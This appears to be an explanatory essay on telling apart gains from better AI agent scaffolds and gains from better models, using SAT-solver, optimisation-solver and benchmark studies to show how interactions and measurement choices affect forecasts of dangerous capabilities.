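# Separating scaffold progress from model progress when forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

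## What is a scaffold, and why separate its progress from the model's?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps. It consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) are fixed. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model, which supplies tools, instructions and memory and calls the model repeatedly until the task ends. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness, the other common name for a scaffold.

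Models and scaffolds both improve over time. Model progress is how much more agents can do when the models improve and the scaffold stays the same. Scaffold progress is how much more a fixed model can do, for the same spending on each task, when people write better scaffolds. Test scores usually combine the two. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, because a forecaster or regulator who tracks only the model will miss whatever the scaffold adds.

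Sources use "scaffold" and "harness" differently. The glossary in Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffold" for what the model works from (its instructions, tool descriptions and remembered context) and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. It acknowledges, however, that product makers call the two together a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses both words for the same thing. An evaluation harness is separate software that hands out test tasks, records the runs and grades them.

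### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in enough detail to follow a single request through it. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

The scaffold first builds the prompt, which is the full text that the model will receive. The prompt contains general instructions (OpenAI writes some of these for particular models), a list of available tools, the limits on what the agent may do to the computer, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder, and, last, the user's one-line message. The tools include web search, a planning tool, and a shell, which runs typed commands.

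Then the model runs once. It outputs either a final message or a request for a tool, in this case the shell command "cat README.md", which prints the file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The model keeps no memory between calls, so this growing prompt is its only record of the task so far.

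The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message with no tool request. Codex then ends the turn and returns control to the user. The message stops the cycle only because of a rule in the scaffold. Another scaffold could respond to the same message by running the project's tests and sending any failures back to the model, or could cut off every run after fifty steps.

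On long tasks, the scaffold also has to keep the record of the work within the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process in one call. When the record passes a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The model then loses any detail the shorter version omits, unless a tool can fetch it again.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put this division of labour into a formula. At step t the agent has a state s_t, which covers its record and any stored memory. The scaffold computes c(s_t), the part that goes to the model. The model, with weights θ, then draws its next action a_t from a probability distribution that depends on that part alone:

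a_t ~ π_θ( · | c(s_t))

The model supplies π_θ. The scaffold supplies c, executes the action, checks the result and updates the state to s_(t+1). On this account, the model chooses the action, and the scaffold builds the context, parses the output, retries, summarises and stops the run.

Many scaffolds do much more than run this loop. In their 2026 analysis of agent test results, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list calls to other models, pre-written guides to particular kinds of task, steps in which the model criticises its own work, and procedures that sample several answers and choose among them by vote.

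### What can raise an agent's score

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the main training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. After that, developers usually build the model into a working system that includes the scaffold.

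A higher score can come from any of these stages, or from the way someone uses the finished model.

| Source of the gain | What changes | Who can make it | Does it work on a model already released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute | A larger main run | The few developers who can pay for one | No, it produces a new model |
| Better training | Algorithms and data, for the same compute | Developers, often using published research | No |
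| Further training after the main run | The weights | The developer, or anyone who holds the weights | Yes, given the weights |
| Larger inference budget | Tokens, money or time spent per task | Whoever pays for the run | Yes |
| Better scaffold | Code, prompts and tools | Anyone who can write software around the model | Yes |

Even without a scaffold, the main pre-training run accounts for only part of a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, was about the same, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pre-training loss does not reflect that later stage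 at all.

The inference budget is the amount of money, time or tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that an agent may use on a task. A larger budget can allow repeated attempts. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5, ten tries raise the chance of success from 50% to 99.9%, with no change to the model or its tools. The extra tries help only if someone can recognise a success, which is easy when a program must pass tests and much harder for a plan for a laboratory experiment. But a scaffold that makes ten attempts will look better than one that makes a single attempt, so a fair comparison of scaffolds must give them the same budget.

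Settings labelled "effort" are a poor measure of that budget. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results on a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. The same model in the same scaffold scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, but the low-effort run cost more, at about $38,000 against $26,000.

### Where the boundary blurs

Counting the weights as the model and everything else as the scaffold is a workable rule, but some cases are hard to classify, such as a model that writes its own tools. When ARC Prize ran Astra in a scaffold that let it execute code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then programs for combat and for moving patrols. These programs do a scaffold's job during the run. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as the part of an agent that is "fixed code rather than model output".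 By that definition, the maze solver would be credited to the model. That seems right for a single run, since a weaker model in the same scaffold might not have produced it. But if a developer saves the solver and ships it with the next version, it becomes part of the scaffold.

Some scaffold features run on the model provider's servers. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes retained reasoning, which carries the model's earlier working over to the next call, and compaction, which shortens long records. Neither changes the weights, so both count as scaffold. However, outsiders cannot freely rebuild them because they cannot see the reasoning involved. ARC Prize now publishes separate scores for a minimal scaffold that is the same for every provider and for one that uses such features. Astra's best results were 62.7% with the minimal scaffold and 99.9% with the provider's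 features.

Scaffold progress and model progress are hardest to separate when a developer trains a model inside its own scaffold. The developer can run reinforcement learning with the model using the finished product's tools and prompts, and adjust the product to the model at the same time. Guo and colleagues describe planning, tool use and error recovery moving from the scaffold into the model's weights in this way. A later gain may then appear only when the model and scaffold run together, so it cannot be credited to either alone. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's Claude models and its Claude Code scaffold benefit from such a pairing, but say that their data cannot show it.

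A direct test found little sign that models do better in their own developer's scaffold. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 coding tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's scaffold and in a neutral one, then did the same with GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's scaffold. Opus solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in the neutral one. With only 80 tasks, the margins of error are wide. For Opus, they run from 10 points worse in Anthropic's scaffold to 7.5 points better. Developers' scaffolds could still give their models a modest advantage, but a large average advantage looks unlikely on these tasks.

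### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could substantially help cause serious harm. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and the ability to act autonomously. In a biology example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, with and without access to a model, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. Developers use such results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for making these decisions in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

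The result depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists further training, better prompts, teams of several agents, and connecting the model to the tools that help it most. Under the framework, evaluators should also match the resources of the attackers they have in mind. The paper gives the framework 75% for thoroughness of elicitation and recommends more detail on those resources.

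Apart from the further training, everything on that list is scaffold work. An evaluation therefore tests an agent, even when the published result names only a model. A success proves that the capability exists, but a failure proves only that one model fell short with the scaffold and budget that the evaluators had. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability. A 2024 forum post on the release of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already given one reason, which is that users have far more time than outside evaluators and will have elicitation techniques that nobody has invented yet.

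### Who can make each kind of gain

Developing a leading system from scratch now takes resources costing hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so developers are few and fairly easy to find. By contrast, OpenAI publishes the code of the Codex scaffold, and anyone can use it with another model whose server accepts the same kind of request. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports adding an open-source scaffold to Opus 5, an Anthropic model that was already on the market and had scored about 30% on ARC-AGI-3 without the scaffold.

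Individuals build scaffolds too. In July 2026 ARC Prize gave third place in a contest to Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who had built a scaffold called "forge" around Gemma-4-31B, a model small enough to run locally. Forge could generate several candidate moves and score them. Its best run had these extra features switched off, which suggests that adding to a scaffold does not always improve it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Gemma, and its developer cannot recall it after release. A scaffold that someone writes two years from now will work with the copies people hold today. The provider of a closed model keeps some control, since it can watch for misuse or withdraw the service.

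Scaffolds may not stay cheap to build. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that firms will use more and more computing power to optimise them, and that large developers are more likely to gain from this than small ones are to catch up. However, secrecy gives the large developers limited protection. For example, the code of Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026.

Three practical decisions depend on separating the two kinds of progress. The first is what to forecast, because a trend in agents' scores combines both kinds, which may grow at different rates and run out at different times. The second is what to regulate. A rule based on a training-compute threshold applies to very large models but does not account for scaffolds that bring smaller ones up to the same level. To compare the two, researchers estimate a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to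 grow to match the scaffold's contribution. The third is when to test again, because evaluators clear a model using the scaffolds available at the time, and the model may remain in use for years while people write better ones.

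## How can an experiment split progress between two parts that work together?

When an old agent and a new one differ in both model and scaffold, comparing their scores cannot show how much each change contributed. The experimenter also has to test the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old scaffold. Testing all four combinations is called a two-by-two comparison. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) used this design to compare about twenty years of progress in logic solvers with about twenty years of progress in the computers that run them.

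### The SAT Time Leap Challenge

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three variables, x1, x2 and x3, and four conditions. At least one variable must be true, at least one must be false, x2 must be true if x1 is, and at least one of x2 and x3 must be true. Setting x1 and x2 to true and x3 to false meets all four conditions.

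A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, which is too many for a program to try when n is in the thousands. A SAT solver is a program that searches them more efficiently. When a modern solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the earlier choices that caused it and adds a condition that rules out the same combination in the rest of the search. Engineers use SAT solvers to check hardware and software designs for errors.

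The Time Leap Challenge ran old and new solvers on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and on a server bought in 2019. Every solver had 900 seconds for each of the same 200 problems, and the score was the number solved in time. The score can rise because a faster machine gets through more steps in 900 seconds or because a better solver needs fewer steps.

There are two versions of the results. The first, from a 2020 conference, used old solvers from 1996 to 2003 and new ones from 2016 to 2019. For the second, dated February 2021, the researchers checked the solvers' answers. They dropped the 1996 solver, Grasp, because a bug in the code that reads the input made its behaviour unpredictable. They also dropped zChaff, from 2001, which had given nine wrong answers. Two solvers from 2003 took their places, and the new machine ran at a lower clock speed that other researchers could reproduce more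 easily. These are the corrected results for the best solver in each group:

| Problems solved, out of 200 | Machine of 1999 | Machine of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best old solver (Forklift, 2003) | 43 | 105 |
| Best new solver (Glucose, 2016) | 105 | 188 |

The new solver on the new machine solved 145 more problems than the old solver on the old machine. If the solver changes first, the score rises from 43 to 105, so the new solver adds 62 problems and the new machine adds the other 83. If the machine changes first, it adds 62 and the solver adds 83. The new solver's contribution is therefore 62 or 83, depending on the order.

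The two numbers differ because of an interaction, which is the part of a gain that appears only when both components improve together. It equals the score with both parts new, minus the two mixed scores, plus the score with both parts old:

188 − 105 − 105 + 43 = 21

Each replacement alone adds 62 problems, which makes 124. The other 21 problems need both.

A common way to get a single number for each part is to average over the two orders, which credits the solver and the machine with 72.5 problems each. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, and it extends to any number of components. Erdil and Besiroglu used it in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) to divide progress among algorithms, computing power and data, because their model combined the three nonlinearly. But the rule splits the interaction equally between the parts,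 and nothing in the experiment shows that an equal split is right.

So the question of what share of the progress came from software has no single answer, but two narrower questions do. The first is what the new solver would have added on the old machine, and the answer is 62 more problems solved. The second is what the 2019 machine would have lost if solver research had stopped in 2003, and the answer is 83 problems. Both questions also apply to agents. A regulator worried about a model that is already public needs to know how much a new scaffold adds to it. Someone explaining why today's agents are so much better than those of two years ago may care more about how much today's models would lose in an old scaffold.

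### How much the answer depends on the solvers

The interaction looked much larger in the first version of the results. The best scores were 73 for the old solver on the old machine, 106 for the new solver on the old machine, 93 for the old solver on the new machine, and 195 for the new solver on the new machine. Software added 33 problems if it came first and 102 if it came last, while hardware added 20 if it came first and 89 if it came last. Averaging the two orders gives software 67.5 of the 122 problems gained and hardware 54.5. The interaction was 69 problems, more than half of the total gain.

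The apparent hardware gain of 20 problems compares two different programs. The 73 came from Grasp, the solver with the bug, which solved only 76 on the new machine. The best old solver on the new machine was siege_v3, which solved 93 problems there, up from 37 on the old machine.

Even in the corrected data, the interaction depends on which solvers represent "old" and "new":

| Solvers compared (corrected data) | Both old | New solver only | New machine only | Both new | Total gain | Interaction |
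|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best old and best new solver | 43 | 105 | 105 | 188 | 145 | 21 |
| Average of the three solvers in each group | 41.3 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 186.3 | 145 | 45 |
| Problems that any of the three solved | 53 | 124 | 134 | 198 | 145 | −7 |
| Forklift and MapleSat19 | 43 | 72 | 105 | 187 | 144 | 53 |
| Knuth's SAT10 and SAT13 | 6 | 30 | 6 | 98 | 92 | 68 |

The first three rows have the same total gain, but their interactions range from −7 to 45. The interaction of −7 arises because adding the two separate gains to the starting score of 53 predicts 205 solved problems, and the test had only 200. A ceiling on the score can make two improvements look as if they overlap when the test has too few hard problems.

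MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, a competition for solvers, but it solved 33 fewer problems than Glucose on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware with large memory caches. Similarly, a model that developers train inside their own scaffold could do worse than other models in an older scaffold.

The last row has the largest interaction. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote several solvers that represent different periods of the field. His SAT10 solver, which uses the dominant method of the early 1990s, solved six problems on both machines, so two decades of hardware progress made no difference to the number solved. His SAT13 solver, which uses the modern method of learning from contradictions, solved 30 problems on the older machine and 98 on the newer one.

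Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues cite the Time Leap Challenge as evidence that algorithmic progress "dominates" in SAT solving. The results for Knuth's solvers give this some support, but in the main comparison, a new solver and a new machine each brought the best score to 105. The Time Leap Challenge itself concluded that there was no clear winner, which fits the numbers better.

### The general form for many models and scaffolds

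An experiment can cross any number of models with any number of scaffolds. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs in all. Within each group of tasks, they described an agent's average score as a sum:

score = mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + noise

In symbols, for model m in scaffold h on repetition r:

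y_mhr = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr

μ is the mean of all the scores. The model effect α_m is how far a model's average across all scaffolds lies above or below that mean, and the scaffold effect β_h is how far a scaffold's average across all models does. The interaction γ_mh is what remains of a pair's average score after subtracting the first three terms. A positive interaction means the pair scores higher than the separate averages of its model and scaffold would predict. The noise ε_mhr is the difference between one repetition's score and the pair's average. If every γ_mh were zero, the effects would be purely additive, and a scaffold would add the same number of points to every model's average score.

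The SAT results fit the same form. The mean of the four scores is 110.25, and a new solver and a new machine each add 36.25. The predicted score for the new pair is therefore 182.75. It scored 188, so γ is 5.25. This is a quarter of the earlier 21 because this method spreads the interaction over all four cells.

Researchers often report the result as shares of variance. They square each term, add the squares over all the runs, and divide by the total. Squaring makes a small term look even smaller. In the SAT results, the interaction is 14% of the gain but only 1% of the variance.

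The shares also depend on what the total includes. Wang and colleagues average over tasks before they divide up the variance, which removes the difference between easy and hard tasks. They find that the scaffold accounts for about a quarter of the variance, a figure that includes all of the interaction between scaffold and model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a coding test, counts every success and failure on 642 tasks separately. With three models and three scaffolds, the task explains 32% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Wang and colleagues' figure for the scaffold is about eighty times larger, but much of that gap comes from the different totals. Of the variance due to model and scaffold alone, the scaffold accounts for about a tenth in the coding test.

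Variance shares also depend on the sample. *Diversity and its causes* recounts the biologist Richard Lewontin's argument that heritability, the share of variation in a trait that comes from genes, depends on the genotypes and environments in the population studied. Similarly, if an experiment used five similar models and included one terrible scaffold, scaffolds would look decisive. *How good is your harness?* instead compares the gain from picking the best scaffold with the gain from picking the best model. This is closer to the choice a user faces, but it also depends on which scaffolds and models are tested.

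### What has to stay fixed

Every combination must be tested on the same tasks, and the tasks must suit all of them. Fichte and colleagues rejected one older set of problems because a modern solver finished almost all of them in under a second each. They ruled out some newer problems as too large for the old machine. The set they chose was still easy for the new solvers, since Glucose had solved 189 of the 200 problems in a trial run. That left little room for higher scores, and other problems could have given a different split.

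Holding something fixed limits what an experiment can measure. In the SAT experiment, both machines ran recent operating systems, so the results leave out two decades of progress in operating systems. The researchers also capped memory at 512 megabytes for each problem because few machines from around 2002 had more. The new machine had 128 gigabytes, and the measured hardware gain leaves out most of that advantage.

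For agents, the inference budget is the easiest factor to overlook. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that switching an OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points on a test of command-line tasks. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, because Terminus 2 was slower and had been running out of time on tasks it could do. Both results are useful, since real users also have limited time, but an experiment run only at the lower budget would have missed the second. Running the comparison at several budgets would show whether a better scaffold lets the model do new things or only lets it finish sooner.

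Versions need the same care. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, studied 134 public entries to SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. Three entries had the same scaffold name and model name, but the number of problems solved rose from 198 to 277 and then to 314. Zhang and colleagues complain that published comparisons rarely disclose the scaffold and almost never hold it constant.

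Measuring the noise requires repeated runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small test with 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved the score by at most four tasks, while rerunning one agent unchanged moved its score from 11 to 13. An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines four noisy scores instead of two. If the four errors are independent and equal in size, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a single score. The interaction of 21 has a standard error of about 12 if we treat the 200 SAT problems as a random sample and the four scores as independent. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the interaction between the best solvers and the machines was positive.

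### When each scaffold has its own benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. Suppose a model scores 60% on one benchmark with scaffold A and 40% on another with scaffold B. The second benchmark might be harder, or scaffold B might be worse, and the 20-point difference alone is not enough to determine the size of each effect. Testing more models with the same pairings does not help, because attributing more of the difference to the benchmark and less to the scaffold would leave every predicted score unchanged.

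Public leaderboards come close to this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine benchmarks with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Most of the benchmarks have their own scaffold. One shared scaffold connects eight of the nine, and a second connects the ninth. Any estimate that separates scaffold effects from benchmark difficulty depends on these two shared scaffolds.

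The researchers then asked how reliably each benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For complete agents, meaning particular models in particular scaffolds, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the models themselves it was between 0.15 and 0.84. More tasks would hardly help. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability of a model ranking cannot exceed

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MS / n)

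where σ²_M is the variance of the differences between models that persist across scaffolds, σ²_MS is the variance of the interaction, and n is the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks does not appear in the formula. With the scaffolds that these benchmarks actually used, unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Only more scaffolds can shrink the interaction term.

A single shared benchmark is not enough either, since a scaffold can help on one kind of task and hurt on another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed about 60,000 results from model safety tests. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about three times as large as the scaffold's average effect. In the most extreme case, changing the scaffold moved one model's safety score on one benchmark by 47.5 percentage points. A researcher who had tested the scaffolds only on that model and benchmark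 would have badly overestimated their general effect.

Gaps in the data can also make the additive model look better than it is. The SWE-bench entries cover 34 scaffolds and 30 models, but only 55 of the 1,020 possible pairs. Liu and colleagues fitted an additive model to a connected group of 20 pairs, and it accounted for 98.9% of the variation. But with ten scaffolds and seven models, the fit had 16 adjustable numbers, nearly enough to match any 20 scores. When they tested directly for interactions, using sets of four pairs like the SAT table, they found them in six of nine sets. For example, one scaffold led another by 95 problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4, an interaction of 44. The entries came from teams that put in different amounts of effort, so these leads don't measure the scaffolds alone.

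### The choice of measure

The SAT calculations so far have used the number of problems solved. Another common measure is log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the fraction of tasks an agent solves. Going from 50% to 51% raises log-odds by 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises them by 0.70. Hardy and colleagues use log-odds because scores near 0% or 100% have little room to move, which distorts comparisons in percentage points. But near 100%, one or two tasks can dominate the result.

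The same four SAT scores give different shares on different measures:

| Measure | New solver's gain on the old machine | New solver's gain on the new machine | Solver's share if it changes first | Solver's share if it changes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 62 | 83 | 43% | 57% |
| Log-odds | 1.40 | 2.65 | 34% | 66% |
| Ratio of problems solved | 2.44 times | 1.79 times | 61% | 39% |

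The solver and the machine reinforce each other when progress is measured in problems solved, and more strongly when it is measured in log-odds. When it is measured in ratios, the interaction is negative, because the new solver multiplied the score by less on the better machine. All three calculations are correct. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* describes the same problem in genetics research on how genes and environments combine. If two effects add exactly on one scale, any nonlinear change of scale creates an interaction, which researchers will detect with a large enough study.

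A fourth measure is how much more computing power the old method would need to match the new one. In the SAT table's one such match, the 2003 solver needed the 2019 machine to solve the 105 problems that the new solver managed on the 1999 machine. At that level, the better solver made up for two decades of hardware progress. The experiment can't provide this measure for 188 problems, because no machine tested was fast enough for the old solver to solve that many.

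The exchange rate can change with the level of performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher accuracy. Improvements still interact when their gains are measured this way. The researchers measured a series of improvements one at a time and multiplied the gains to get a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9.

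The choice of method can change the conclusion about what drives AI progress as a whole. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms since 2014 had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 22,000, while compute itself grew about a million-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth in compute made up slightly under two-thirds of the total. The paper also applied the Shapley method to the models' errors in predicting text. By that measure, scaling up compute and data accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, depending on which models were compared.

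The choice of measure should therefore depend on the question. A company choosing a scaffold cares about the number of tasks completed, so points are enough. Applying a rule that sets its limit in training compute requires the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain, even though that gain may differ between capability levels.

Some interactions remain however the scores are rescaled. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a psychology paper, explains how to identify them. If the new version of a part is better in both settings and only the size of its lead varies, as in the SAT results, some rescaling of the scores will remove the interaction. If the order reverses, no rescaling that keeps higher scores higher can remove it. Liu and colleagues found such a reversal between two scaffolds, Agentless and epam-ai-run. One solved more problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet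 and the other solved more with GPT-4o, so which of the two is better depends on the model.

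## How much of the progress of solvers and chess engines came from software?

Developers and enthusiasts have kept old versions of solvers and chess engines for decades, so researchers can run them on modern computers and compare them with new ones. On problems that both old and new programs can solve, between a third and two-thirds of the progress came from software, by most estimates. But even on a modern computer, the old solvers failed on many problems that today's solvers finish in minutes, and nearly all the progress on those problems came from software.

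### Linear and mixed-integer programming

A linear program is a problem of finding the cheapest way to do something within a set of limits, where the cost and the limits are all weighted sums of the quantities to choose. An airline might use one to plan its schedule. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers, because an airline cannot send 3.5 planes, and this makes the problem much harder. A solver usually starts by ignoring the whole-number rule. If the answer comes out as 3.5 planes, the solver splits the problem into two, one with at most three planes and one with at least four, and solves each the same way. Hard problems can split into millions of subproblems.

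Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared commercial solvers from about 2001 with those from about 2020. They ran both generations on the same modern computer and took each generation's fastest time on each problem. To measure the hardware gain, they ran an old version of CPLEX, a leading solver, on a Pentium III and on the modern computer.

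| | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that both generations solved within 24 hours | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |
| Speed-up from hardware | about 20 times | about 20 times |
| Speed-up from software | about 9 times | about 50 times |
| Combined speed-up | about 180 times | about 1,000 times |
| Software's share, in orders of magnitude | 42% | 57% |

Each combined speed-up is the product of the two figures above it. The hardware tests used only linear problems, so the figure of 1,000 assumes that a faster computer helps just as much with mixed-integer ones. Koch and colleagues measured the combined speed-up directly on nine mixed-integer problems, comparing the old solvers on the old computer with the new solvers on the new one. The speed-ups ranged from 33 times to almost 44,000 times.

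The averages also cover only problems that the old solvers could finish. The benchmark set of MIPLIB 2017, a standard test collection, has 240 mixed-integer problems. None of the old solvers could finish 149 of them within 24 hours on the modern computer, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average.

Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed for those 149 problems, so the true overall speed-up is unknown. A common workaround is to count a failed solver as finishing exactly at the time limit, but the estimate then depends on the limit. On MIPLIB 2017, the overall speed-up is 37 times with a one-hour limit and 335 times with a 24-hour limit. Counting each failure as ten times the limit raises the 24-hour figure to 1,647. Koch and colleagues therefore report both a speed-up of 50 times on the problems that both generations solved and the share of problems that only the new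 solvers could solve, which was 62%.

They also describe a typical history for a hard problem. At first no solver can finish it, and the first solution almost always comes from a better algorithm. After that, better algorithms and faster computers both shorten the solving time. Once the problem is easy, further speed-ups come mostly from hardware.

The number of subproblems helps to explain this. The old solver split a problem called cap6000 into 16,768 subproblems, while the new one doesn't need to split it at all, and the total speed-up was 2,680 times. For another problem, mas76, the number of subproblems fell by only about 60%, and the total speed-up was 57 times. Once a problem no longer needs splitting, a better search has few subproblems left to remove. Faster computers do little to make more problems solvable. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so giving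 those solvers twelve times as long added very few solutions.

Better software can reduce the benefit of better hardware. Much of the recent hardware gain comes from processors with more cores, which can work on many subproblems at once. A solver that creates fewer subproblems gives those cores less to do. Koch and colleagues say that the two kinds of progress complemented each other better in the past.

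Dangerous-capability evaluations often use tasks that agents cannot yet complete, much like the problems that early solvers could not solve. If scaffolds behave like solver algorithms, their average benefit on tasks that agents already manage will understate how much a better scaffold can help on these tasks.

### Why the speed-ups for one solver disagree

Koch and colleagues review several earlier studies of CPLEX. The hardest problems gained far more than the average:

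| Versions of CPLEX | Problems | Average speed-up from software | Results on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2001 | 677 linear | 2.3 times | over 20 times for the largest models |
| 5.0 (1997) to 8.0 (2002) | 758 mixed-integer | 12 times | 528 times where the old version took over 27 hours |
| 8.0 (2002) to 12.5 (2012) | 2,928 mixed-integer | 4.7 times | up to 78.6 times on problems that challenged version 8.0 |
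| 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007) | 1,734 mixed-integer | 67.9 times | share solved within the time limit rose from 15% to 67% |

In another of these studies, which covered linear programs from 1987 to 2001, machines and algorithms each became about a thousand times faster. Over the next two decades, algorithms for linear programs became only nine times faster. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in 2001 would have greatly overestimated software progress, even though the trend had lasted more than a decade.

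*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017), a set of slides from the solver company Gurobi, gives a speed-up of 29,530 times between the two versions in the last row of the table, on nearly the same set of problems. That is more than 400 times the speed-up in the table.

The larger number is the product of the speed-ups from each version to the next. Such a product can overstate the total speed-up if each step counts only some of the problems. Suppose four new versions each solve a different quarter of the problems ten times faster, and each step counts only the problems it affected. The product is 10,000, although no problem is solved more than ten times faster. Something like this could explain the gap between the two numbers. The smaller number can understate the speed-up, because the 1991 version ran out of time on 85% of the problems, and counting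 those runs as taking only the time limit makes it look faster than it was.

Bixby includes the later gains of Gurobi's solver and calculates that software has become 1.3 million times faster since 1991, or about 80% faster each year. Koch and colleagues' factor of 50 is equivalent to 22% a year. Bixby also estimates that today's software on a 1991 computer would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on today's computer. That would mean software contributed much more than hardware, but the estimate relies on the same chain of products, and Gurobi has an interest in the result.

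### Thirty years of SAT solvers on one machine

Counting solved problems avoids some of these difficulties. For *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) collected the winners of two decades of SAT competitions, along with a few older solvers, and ran them all on the same type of 2016 computer. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per problem.

*30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) reports how many of the 2022 competition's 400 problems solvers from different years could solve. Grasp, from 1997, solved 7, and Limmat, the winner in 2002, solved 49. The 2008 version of MiniSat solved 190, and the 2021 version of Kissat solved 284. These counts are hard to reconcile with some researchers' earlier claim that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades.

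The old solvers needed repairs before they could run properly. Some silently cut off long lines of input, and others failed on 64-bit machines. The patch files total 9,758 lines. After the repairs, no two solvers gave contradictory answers on the six sets of problems in the 2023 paper. Biere and colleagues had told Fichte and colleagues that old solvers gave wrong answers in the first version of the Time Leap Challenge.

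Most years brought little progress, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, after solvers began to simplify the formula before searching for a solution. Every run used the same hardware, so the comparison measures only the software gain and cannot show how much hardware contributed.

### Three sources of progress in chess

Chess has a longer record than most fields, and a common scale. An Elo rating summarises a player's results in one number. If one player has a rating D points higher than another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

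E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

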